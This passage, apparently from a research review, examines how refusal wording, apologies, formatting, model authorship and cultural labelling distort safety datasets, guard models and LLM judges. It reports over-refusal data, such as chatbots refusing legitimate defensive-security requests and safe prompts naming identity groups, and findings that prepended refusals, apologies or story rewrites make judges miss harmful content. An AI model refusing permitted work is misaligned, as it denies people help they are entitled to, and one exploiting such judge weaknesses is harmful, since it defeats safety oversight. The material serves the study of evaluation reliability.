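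To see what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues took three older models without extensive safety training and trained one version of each on the helpful part of the dataset and another on the whole dataset. The helpful-only version of GPT-2 Large refused 0.08% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 0.10% of its safe ones, while the version trained on the whole dataset refused 61.24% and 33.74%. Training on the whole dataset made the model much more likely to refuse, but only somewhat better at telling which prompts to refuse. Its discriminability (d′), a signal detection measure that Gupta and Tanwisuth used, was only about 0.7, compared with averages near 2.4 for the newer models in their study.

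Some of those refusals may have been expressions of confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, including a plain apology, and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the fully trained GPT-2's replies and 0.1% of the helpful-only version's. Crowdworkers had preferred confused replies to harmful ones, and the phrase search then counted similar replies as safe.

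The dataset also links refusal to particular groups of people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harmless part, where the prompts are mostly provocations, while "old" and "young" are more frequent in the helpful part. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that used the word "older". Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered its refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 33.74% to 23.18%, but also lowered its refusals of unsafe prompts from 61.24% to 49.18%. One of the other two models refused slightly more safe prompts after the filtering. Keyword filtering is therefore a weak remedy, and Chehbouni and colleagues don't recommend it.

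### Counting refusals by their phrases

Researchers still count refusals by searching for phrases, because this takes little effort and is easy to repeat. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how often chatbots refuse to help people who defend computer systems. Its 2,390 conversations come from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose.

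Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand to check the phrase search. The search matched their majority label on 80.0% of the responses (kappa 0.60), but it classed 50.0% as refusals, compared with the researchers' 35.0%. It therefore flagged 100 responses, 35 of them wrongly, and missed 5 of the 70 refusals.

Warnings probably account for many of the false alarms, because the search looks for phrases such as "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. This affects the study's main result, that models refused 30.5% of requests containing attack vocabulary and 11.2% of the others. Answers about attacks are likely to include more warnings, so the search could find a gap even if the models helped equally often with both kinds of request.

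Campbell and colleagues describe their refusal rates as upper bounds, because the search flagged more responses than the humans did. Whether that's right depends on the sample. They call it random, but the search flagged half of it and only 12.2% of the full dataset, so flagged responses must have been heavily overrepresented. Suppose half the sample came from flagged responses and half from the rest. The estimated true refusal rate would then be

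0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123

which is almost exactly the reported rate. Five missed refusals in 100 unflagged responses look negligible in the sample, but unflagged responses make up most of the dataset, and the misses would cancel out the false alarms. With only five to go on, the estimate is rough, but it's enough to put the upper bound in doubt.

### Refusals come in many forms

A phrase search also doesn't show why a model declined. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories and separates requests that a model should not fulfil from those it cannot fulfil. A text-only model may use the same words to refuse to describe a photograph and to refuse to help with a burglary, but only the second refusal is about safety.

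The wording of refusals is also changing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, compared OpenAI and Anthropic models over time. Models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. A search for apologies would therefore miss many current refusals. Guards may have a similar problem if they learned from older models' refusals.

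Li and colleagues propose a taxonomy with three layers. The first records whether the response carries out the request fully, partly or not at all. This label depends on what the response delivers, since a response can contain a refusal and then give help, or offer help and not give it. The second layer records the reason for declining, and the third records how the model expresses it. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to label the responses. In a check of 100 responses, GPT-5.5's first-layer label matched the human label 95 times.

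The models declined 77% of the requests, complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%, and a provider's filter blocked the remaining 2%. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason, while references to company policy or the model's own limits were rare. One in ten refusals didn't directly say that the model was declining, which makes them hard to find by searching for phrases. In 39% of refusals, the model offered a substantive alternative, such as safer information. Neither a refusal label nor a phrase search shows whether the content of that alternative is harmless.

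The term "partial compliance" has conflicting meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues use it for a response that delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, so they count it as a kind of compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a deliberately vague answer that stays on topic, contains nothing actionable and doesn't mention that anything was left out, and counts it as a refusal. The two studies' figures for partial compliance therefore aren't comparable.

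### How wording affects human raters

Zheng and colleagues studied how people react to different refusals. Their 480 participants each rated eight prompt-response pairs, for a total of 3,840. Each participant pretended to ask a chatbot ordinary questions, half with a benign motive and half with a malicious one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to offend people with. For some participants the chatbot answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the others it did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance, in five styles.

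One question asked how ethically appropriate the response was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The differences below are sums of regression coefficients from the appendix of *Let Them Down Easy!*, relative to a full answer to a benign request.

| Response | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −1.92 | −1.28 |
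| Redirection to a related topic | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Direct refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

When the motive was malicious, participants rated a refusal with an explanation 0.69 points higher than a direct refusal, although both withheld the answer. If annotators react the same way when labeling a dataset, the labels will partly reflect how politely or fully a model declines.

The user's motive appears to affect ratings, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that its effect is negligible. Participants rated a direct refusal about a point higher when the motive was malicious, and rated full compliance slightly lower, so the effects nearly cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues also report that refusals provoke worse reactions when the motive is malicious, but they base this on individual regression coefficients. The motive and the response style together determine which group a participant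 was in, so a regression that includes all three has no unique values for those coefficients. Only the sums of the coefficients are meaningful, and the rating differences above come from those sums.

The high ratings for full compliance don't show that people approve of harmful help, because the questions were innocuous and the researchers had checked that no response contained harmful content. The participants were also playing the person who had just been refused, which may have made them rate refusals more harshly than an outside annotator would.

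Automatic raters ranked the styles differently from the participants. Zheng and colleagues scored the same five styles with five reward models, which developers use to steer a chatbot's training, and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to refuse in the style that the participants liked least. However, the rankings may be partly justified. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a vague answer can still include harmful information or make a harmful aim seem legitimate, and a direct refusal avoids both problems.

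## How length, format and tone affect safety labels and judges

Length, lists, apologies and tone can act as proxies for harm, just as refusal wording can. These features of style may correlate with a dataset's labels even when every label is correct, or they may cause the person or model assigning the labels to get some wrong.

### Style in the data and style in the judging

If 80% of the safe responses in a dataset begin with an apology and none of the harmful ones do, a classifier trained on the data can learn to detect apologies, even if every label is right.

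Suppose apologies are equally common in safe and harmful responses, but the annotator is more lenient towards responses that contain one. The annotator will then label some harmful responses "safe". A better annotator would fix this problem.

Researchers test whether style is confounded with the labels in a dataset by keeping the labels fixed and measuring how well style alone predicts them. To test whether style affects a judge, they change a response's style, keep its content, and check whether the verdict changes.

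Each problem can cause the other. A judge trained on the first dataset may learn to be lenient towards responses that apologise, much as the guards that Feng and colleagues tested were lenient towards refusals. If that judge then labels new responses, its mistakes create a correlation between apologies and the "safe" label in the new dataset.

A high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge recognises safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?* that if most of the safe responses in a validation set contain apologies, a judge that detects apologies will agree with the humans about as well as one that recognises safety.

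### Five changes that shouldn't affect the verdict

To test this directly, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had specialist annotators write 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five models generated responses, which the researchers grouped into 2,303 pairs. Half the pairs concern child sexual abuse material and only 108 concern self-harm. People marked the better response in each pair, and 11 judge models from five families then chose the safer response or declared a tie.

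The researchers made five changes. They added an apology at the start of a response, a made-up source, or a closing offer of other help. They had a model rephrase the response at greater length without changing its meaning. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw the two responses.

In the first test, the judge compared each response with an altered copy of that response, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage the original won. It runs from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means either that the judge declared ties or that its errors cancelled out.

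In the second test, which is closer to ordinary use, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they altered all of its responses. A positive score for position means the judge favoured the response presented first.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Apology, response against its copy | Apology, model against model | Position, model against model |
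|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
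| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The paper's best-known figure, a shift of up to 98%, comes from the first test, in which GPT-4 Turbo called the apologetic copy safer in at least 97% of comparisons. Even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison when two responses are otherwise identical, so this result doesn't mean an apology would reverse 97% of its verdicts in a real evaluation. When responses differ in content, the content usually matters more, and GPT-4 Turbo's shift was 15 points. That is still large, since a habit of apologising could move one of two evenly matched models from 50% to 65%.

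Swapping the order of the responses had an even larger effect between models, moving win rates by up to 29 points. Added sources lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points and never raised it noticeably. Longer wording and offers of other help moved it by at most 2 points. The small effect of length is surprising because earlier studies found that judges favour long answers. Those answers may also have contained more information, whereas here the meaning stayed the same.

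Random variation can't explain the larger shifts. When the researchers repeated the test unchanged, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points.

Agreement with humans was a poor predictor of robustness. Command R Plus was among the least sensitive to apologies but tied for the lowest agreement, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but strongly favoured the apologetic copy. The agreement rates may understate how well the judges recognised safety, because the human annotators could pick the higher-quality of two equally safe responses, whereas the judges were instructed to declare a tie.

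### What a jury of judges can remove

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury had the larger model from each family and another had the smaller ones. A third had Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers picked for their robustness, agreement with humans and opposite position biases.

The three-member jury was the most robust and much less sensitive than most individual judges, but apologies and position still affected it. All three juries agreed with humans 70% or 71% of the time, which only matches the best single judge. The researchers chose the three jurors using results from the same responses and changes, so the jury might do less well on new ones.

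Voting helps when jurors make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently errs on 20% of comparisons, the majority errs on about 10%. If each errs on 60%, the majority errs on about 65%, so voting makes a shared bias slightly worse. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B have opposite position biases, which can partly cancel out. But both favour apologies, and Command R Plus is close to neutral, so no juror offsets that bias.

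### The same responses retold as stories

A judge that labels one response at a time can't be biased by position, but style can still affect it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four such judges on 100 responses from JailbreakBench's human-labelled set, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, formal news and a story. When people labelled the rewritten responses, at least 99% of their labels for each style matched the original labels.

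| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | Bulleted list | News | Story | Safe responses flagged: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Turning the responses into stories raised the false negative rate of HarmBench's judge by 0.24, the largest increase among the judges tested. Turning them into lists made little difference. Each rate comes from only 50 responses, so the increase for HarmBench's judge amounts to 12 responses. WildGuard's rate rose by 0.10, or 5 responses. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but that is the new rate.)

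For three of the judges, stories also reduced false alarms, which suggests that the style made them less likely to call anything harmful. The signal detection measures used earlier for refusals can distinguish this from a reduced ability to tell harmful text from safe text. ShieldGemma's criterion (c) rose from 0.64 to 1.14 while its discriminability (d′) barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.23, so a lower threshold for stories would catch most of the harmful ones it missed. The d′ of HarmBench's judge fell from 1.95 to 1.44, and changing the threshold would not fully restore its performance.

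Some stories may also really have been less harmful. Rewriting may have removed a few practical details without changing the human's yes-or-no label, and a judge that looks for usable instructions would be right to rate those stories as less harmful.

### Newer judges

Most of these judges date from 2024. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on newer judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The researchers added a short fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, leaving the original text intact. They counted how many correct verdicts changed and compared that with each judge's noise floor, the rate at which it contradicts itself on identical input.

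Additions that only changed the tone had little effect on most judges. They reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, compared with noise floors of 0.5% and 0.3%. For every other language model judge, the figure was 0.6% or less.

Additions that also made a new claim had a larger effect. A refusal placed before harmful content reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard's. Another added claim reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. These additions may not be purely style, since they change what the response asserts, but the harmful content was still there. Human reviewers checked 100 reversals and confirmed that 90 were judge errors. In the other ten, the benchmark's own label was wrong.

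Some additions made judges stricter. A moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful responses that it had missed without it, so a cautious tone doesn't always make a response look safer.

Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same judge lowered GPT-4o mini's rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. New instructions to grade only actionable content cut it to 1.7%. However, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges largely keep their built-in boundary between safe and unsafe even when instructions set a different policy.

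GPT-4o mini's errors also depended on which model wrote the response. The added refusal reversed its verdict on 39% of Vicuna-13B's harmful responses and 26% of Llama-2-7B's, but on 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four models often refused before complying, this judge would greatly overstate Vicuna's safety relative to the other three.

The 2025 and 2026 studies don't establish that judges have improved. Claude 3 Haiku favoured apologies in the 2025 study and its successor hardly reacted in 2026, but the results aren't directly comparable because choosing between two responses reveals weaker preferences than labelling one. GPT-4o mini, the only judge in both studies, was sensitive in both. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized judges, so their results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

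Newer judges still disagree with each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the judges unreliable on financial advice and more reliable on overt harms such as violence. Their consistency also varied with the safety criterion, and the language and style of the text could affect it.

### How recognisable a model's writing is

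Style becomes a confound when the models that wrote the responses have recognisable writing habits and differ in how often they write harmful responses. These habits are easy to detect. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified which chatbot wrote a new response with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

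To find out which features of the text identify its author, the researchers removed or altered parts of it and trained new classifiers on the result.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

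Word choice is a large part of what reveals a response's authorship, but no single feature explains everything. In a separate test on four smaller models, asking for short answers lowered the accuracy of identifying authorship only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Standardising length and formatting in a dataset therefore leaves most of the clues to authorship in place.

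*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. A simple classifier identified which of eight models wrote a response 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After full paraphrasing and the removal of formatting, capitals and punctuation, it was right 55.9% of the time. This study had more candidate models, a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts, so its lower starting accuracy doesn't show that newer models write more alike.

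Related models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues' classifier separated pairs of Llama models 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Training on the same text also makes models harder to distinguish. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. This supports the earlier suspicion about PKU-SafeRLHF, whose three response generators were all trained on the same 52,000 examples. A model can also pick up habits from another model's responses. Two copies of one Qwen model, one trained on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, could be told apart 98.9% of the time.

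Both studies used ordinary requests, not harmful ones. Short refusals may give a classifier less information, although Sun and colleagues got about 50% accuracy from only the first token (a word or part of a word) of a response.

### From the author to the label

In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, Gemma 3 27B gave about 370 harmful responses and Qwen 2.5 14B gave about 90, out of about 6,000 each. Guessing whether a response is safe only from which of these two models wrote it is no more accurate than always guessing "safe", because most responses from both models are safe.

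That changes if someone balances the labels, as builders of training sets often do. Suppose they keep all 460 harmful responses and draw 460 safe ones at random. About 224 of the safe responses will be Gemma's and 236 Qwen's. A classifier that labels every Gemma response harmful and every Qwen response safe is then right on 370 + 236 = 606 of 920 responses, or 66%, without learning anything about harm. If it told the two models apart only 90% of the time, it would still be right on about 63%.

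*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) audits BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0, keeping all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. This prevents a classifier from memorising prompts, but the classifier can still use a model's habits as a shortcut, because they recur from one prompt to the next.

A different paper titled *Style over Substance* (2026) provides direct evidence of such a shortcut outside safety. It studied human preferences between descriptions of emotions written by several systems. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always picking the system with the higher win rate matched 66% of the human choices. When people preferred the system with the lower win rate, trained judges still picked the one with the higher win rate on 63% to 80% of pairs. The judges had evidently learned which systems tend to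 win and used that to choose.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar authors

If guard models rely on patterns typical of the models whose responses they were trained on, they should do worse on other models' responses. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on ten models' responses to attacks, with a separate score for each model's responses. One version of Aegis-Guard had an F1 of 89.3 on Zephyr's responses and 31.2 on Llama 2's, while WildGuard's scores ranged only from 80.0 to 94.5. Aegis-Guard was trained on Mistral's responses and WildGuard on a wider mix, so Liu and colleagues suggest that training on a single model's responses makes a guard less robust.

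That may be true, but it probably isn't the full explanation. Eight of the nine guards, including some trained on varied data, scored lowest on Llama 2's responses. One of the eight was the original Llama Guard, which Meta trained on responses from Llama models, so unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain its low score.

Llama 2 may have produced fewer harmful responses, which lowers a guard's F1 even when the guard works equally well. A guard that catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 84 if half the responses are harmful, but 59 if a tenth of them are.

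Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem, since their accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text, but the evidence is mixed. One of the two detectors in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) missed 23.25% of GPT-5.2's text but only 0.76% of DeepSeek V3.2's, while the other missed about 3.5% of each. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found that detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's, though detectors transferred more consistently between other models.

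Other detectors performed almost as well on models they weren't trained on. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a detector trained only on ChatGPT's text had an AUC of at least 0.976 on five unfamiliar models. Changing the source of the questions lowered performance more than changing the model that wrote the text, and reduced one detector to roughly chance. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained detectors of false statements on five models and tested them on a sixth, where the average AUC fell only from 0.840 to 0.808.

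None of these detectors is designed to detect harm, but their results suggest that a classifier's performance often drops only slightly on text from an unfamiliar model and occasionally drops a lot. A developer would therefore have to measure the drop for each new model.

### When style is evidence

A judge should sometimes take a warning into account. If someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, a sentence about which products not to mix with it could prevent an injury. Removing that sentence makes the response more dangerous, and a careful annotator might change the label. The warning is part of what makes the response safe, so it isn't a confound under the definition given earlier. A disclaimer above working instructions for fraud can be a confound, because the instructions are just as useful to a fraudster without it.

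*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety for models that handle images as well as text, checks responses against the safety warning that the situation calls for. Models sometimes gave plausible but wrong safety advice, which the benchmark counts as an error, so the warning must also be correct. GPT-5-series models were less accurate judges than GPT-4o because they put too much weight on whether a response strictly violated the warning.

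Length and format can also be evidence of how harmful a response is. A long response to a harmful request may contain more usable steps than a short one, and a numbered list may make those steps easier to follow. A classifier that ignored everything correlated with length would lose some of that information. *Style over Substance* raises the same concern about its own attempt to remove style from preference scores, which may also have removed real differences in quality. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant avoided this problem by making responses longer without adding information, so any change in the verdict had to come from the wording.

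## Cultural assumptions and stereotypes in generated responses

Responses that a model writes for a safety dataset reflect its cultural assumptions as well as its writing habits. If a user asks whether it's OK to eat frog meat, a model that follows Western norms may answer that it is safe and considered a delicacy. That answer would pass an ordinary safety filter but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies, as Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar point out in *FanarGuard* (2025).

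Cultural assumptions can enter a dataset through the writer of the prompt, the model that answers it, the translation, and the people or rules that set the label. When two datasets differ in all of these, a gap between a guard model's scores on them can't be attributed to any one.

### One benchmark, three ways of making it

SEA-SafeguardBench covers seven Southeast Asian countries and has three subsets, which Tasawong and colleagues built in different ways.

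| | General | In-the-wild | Content generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Three existing English datasets | Native speakers | Local topics that a model worked into templates |
| Responses | The same English datasets | None | GPT-4o, in English |
| Local-language version | Machine translation, edited by native speakers | Written by the native speakers | Professional translation |
| Labels | Carried over from the English originals | Set by the writer of the prompt | Vote of annotators from the country |

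The general subset has little local content. Its labels are identical in all eight languages, although the translators were allowed to make the wording ruder where that sounded more natural. Some translations may therefore be more severe than the English text on which their labels are based.

For the in-the-wild subset, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and harmful prompts about them. Each pair had to share a subject, so the name of a festival or a politician can't reveal the label. Guards did very well on this subset. Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUPRC of 97.3 on the English versions, compared with 93.9 on the general prompts, so unfamiliar names alone don't seem to confuse it. Phrasing might still help a guard guess the label. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) note in *SEA-Guard* that synthetic safety datasets often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones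 as commands, and people who know which label they are writing for could easily do the same.

The content-generation subset is the only one with both local topics and newly generated responses. It began with 120 things that people should not do in each country. Templates turned each into requests to encourage it, explain how to do it, or present it as acceptable. GPT-4o answered in English, and the researchers kept the 215 pairs per country where the text fitted the topic and GPT-4o had not refused. Translators then produced the local-language versions. The Burmese responses are therefore translations of what GPT-4o wrote in English about Myanmar, which may differ from what it would have told someone who asked in Burmese.

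Few of these responses were harmful. The paper's breakdown of prompt and response labels covers 3,225 pairs, slightly more than the 3,010 it reports elsewhere. Even after refusals were removed, 57% of the responses to harmful prompts were safe, as were more than 99% of the responses to safe prompts. The choice of generator probably contributed, since the researchers picked GPT-4o after an evaluation in which GPT models were among the safest. A less safe model would have produced a different mix of labels for the same prompts.

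### Whose norms set the label

Annotators from each country judged whether a text was harmful under a standard list of hazards and whether it suited the country's traditions and regulations. They agreed well on clearly safe and clearly harmful items. They agreed less about responses than about prompts, and less about local topics than about general ones. For example, some annotators considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe.

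Tasawong and colleagues added a third label, "sensitive", for text that might upset some group without being harmful. An item received this label if most annotators chose it or if no label had a clear majority. The label therefore covers both text that people agree is mildly offensive and text that some find harmless and others find unacceptable.

In the final labels, 52% of the content-generation prompts and 33% of the responses were sensitive. The share of sensitive prompts ranged from 37% for Thailand to 70% for Singapore. This variation may come from who did the labelling as well as from differences between the countries. The annotators were students at leading universities, with 3 to 15 for each language. Six Tamil speakers represent Singapore, where Tamil speakers are a small minority. The paper says that four people labelled each pair, yet it lists only three Filipino annotators.

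A small group of annotators can't settle what a country considers acceptable. An older or more rural group might judge the same text differently and so label it differently.

### What the "sensitive" label does to the scores

Existing guards only distinguish safe from harmful, so Tasawong and colleagues had to label each sensitive item as one or the other. They counted sensitive prompts as safe because a model can still answer them carefully, and sensitive responses as harmful because there is no later step to add that care. Both choices are reasonable for a deployed system, but a guard that treats sensitive content the same way in prompts and responses will lose points on one of the two tests.

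Guards scored on average about 36 points lower on content-generation prompts than on general ones. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this gap to a poor understanding of local norms. Their appendix gives results without the sensitive items. The table shows AUPRC on the English versions.

| Guard | General prompts | Content-generation prompts | Content-generation prompts without sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
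| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted as a guard | 92.0 | 67.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 56.7 | 89.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 53.8 | 89.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 52.2 | 83.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 45.5 | 76.5 |
| Guessing | 58 | 22 | about 46 |

For most of these guards, nearly all of the gap disappears. Part of the recovery comes from a higher baseline, because random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, which is only 22% when the sensitive prompts count as safe. The rest comes from no longer penalising guards for flagging sensitive prompts. Llama 3.3's false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on the share of harmful items in the same way, fell from 37.2% to 11.9%.

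Tasawong and colleagues give little weight to results that exclude sensitive items, because they see these items as the central challenge of cultural safety. This is reasonable, since removing the hard cases makes any test easier. But an error on a sensitive item doesn't necessarily mean that a guard has misunderstood the culture. The guard may have flagged a request that two of the four annotators also considered unsafe. A better guard would express doubt about such requests, but the three that the researchers examined usually gave sensitive items very high or very low scores.

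The results for Myanmar show how much a model's score can depend on the label given to sensitive prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B scored an F1 of 16.9 on the English prompts about Myanmar and more than 40 on those about every other country. The paper concludes that the model underrepresents Burmese culture. But only 8 of the 215 Myanmar prompts were harmful, and the published rates imply that about 42 of the model's 45 false alarms were on sensitive prompts. Without the sensitive prompts, its F1 was 62.5.

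Guards scored about 21 points lower on content-generation responses than on general ones. The share counted as harmful is similar in the two subsets (39% and 42%), so the rarity of harmful responses can't explain the drop. It mostly reflects how guards handle text that annotators called sensitive or couldn't agree on. Of the content-generation responses counted as harmful, 85% are sensitive, and only 172 responses in the whole subset have the harmful label. Leaving out the sensitive responses doesn't give a clear answer either, because under 9% of the remainder are harmful. For Myanmar, only eight harmful responses remain, apparently four texts in two languages each.

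Differences in policy may also explain some errors on the in-the-wild prompts. Llama Guard did not flag a request for a rude way to scold subordinates or one to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy, both of which the Thai annotators considered harmful. The benchmark's guidelines count anything that breaks a local taboo as harmful, whereas the guard follows a list of hazards such as violent crime and defamation. It could therefore pass both requests even if it can detect that Thai readers would object.

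### Language, culture and generator

Every item in SEA-SafeguardBench also exists in English, so the effect of language can be estimated. Guards scored 5.7 points lower on prompts in the local languages in the general subset, 6.1 lower in the in-the-wild subset and 5.4 lower in the content-generation subset. For responses, the drops were 5.7 and 5.8 points. The gap is about the same size whether or not the content is local, so it seems to come from the guards' weaker handling of these languages, perhaps with some translation error. It was largest in Tamil and Burmese.

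Tasawong and colleagues also used the in-the-wild prompts as a prompt-only benchmark to test chatbots. On the cultural prompts, Llama 3.1 70B gave safe responses to 83.2% of the English versions and 70.9% of the local-language ones. Part of this drop may come from a change of judge, because PolyGuard-Ministral judged the English responses and Gemma 3 27B judged the others. The general subset is better evidence that the model is less safe in these languages, because Llama Guard 3 judged both versions. The safe rate there fell by less, from 90.9% to 83.6%.

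GPT-4o wrote every response in the content-generation subset, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the response generator. If guard models perform poorly on these responses, the cause could be the local topics, GPT-4o's tendency to comply cautiously, or both.

An Arabic benchmark from Fatehkia and colleagues has 1,008 questions about norms in Arab societies. Most came from the logs of the Fanar chatbot, where users had flagged a response as culturally wrong. Five models answered about 250 questions each, some shared across models and some sampled at random, and three bilingual annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. About 20% of the responses from Fanar and ALLaM, two models designed for Arabic users, scored below 3, compared with 30% to 37% for the three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o.

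With 250 responses per model, each rate has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the gap between the two groups is probably real. The gap is also more convincing because many questions entered the benchmark after Fanar had answered them badly, and selecting them for that reason should have counted against Fanar. So the choice of generator can affect how often a stored response breaks a cultural norm, even when the questions are comparable. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the questions were chosen to draw bad responses.

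### Adapting English data to other cultures

Few teams can afford to hire native speakers for every language, so many start from English data. NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) expanded the English dataset Aegis 2.0 into 386,661 samples in English and eight other languages.

A model first picked out the samples tied to a particular culture. A second model, Mixtral-8x22B, rewrote these for each target culture by changing names, food, festivals and other references. It rewrote them in English because the researchers found open models weak in other languages. Four models then voted on the safety of each rewritten sample, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. Google Translate then translated the remaining samples into the target languages. Finally, the researchers translated each sample back into English and dropped it if a guard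 model gave the original and the back-translation different labels.

This procedure protects against mistakes, but it also removes the cases in which culture matters most. Suppose a question about wine is safe in the original but unsafe when the setting changes to a country where alcohol is taboo. The jury would correctly relabel the sample, and the filter would discard it because the label had changed. The remaining samples are equally safe or equally harmful in both places, with different names and dishes. A guard trained on them can learn to recognise harm in unfamiliar settings, but has little chance to learn that norms differ between settings.

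The adaptation was also uneven. GPT-4o rated its quality at 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the researchers found samples that Mixtral had returned unchanged or altered only superficially. A guard trained on the adapted data averaged 82.8 across eight tests, against 81.7 for one trained on plain translations. It gained 4 points on prompts from PolyGuard, which are mostly translations of general English data, but less than 1 point on CultureGuard's own test prompts and responses. The small benefit may therefore come from more varied training text and have little to do with culture. The responses also still come originally from the two models that wrote Aegis 2.0, so the link between Gemma's refusals and the "safe" label probably persists in all the new languages.

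Both CultureGuard and FanarGuard used Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. Google Translate's errors seem to be uncommon but can be serious. Three annotators gave FanarGuard's Arabic translations an average of 4.49 out of 5 on more than 200 pairs. The worst error changed "euthanasia" to "medical abortion". FanarGuard's pipeline scores each sample in one language and copies the score to the other, so the Arabic text about abortion would have received a score meant for euthanasia.

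### A separate score for culture

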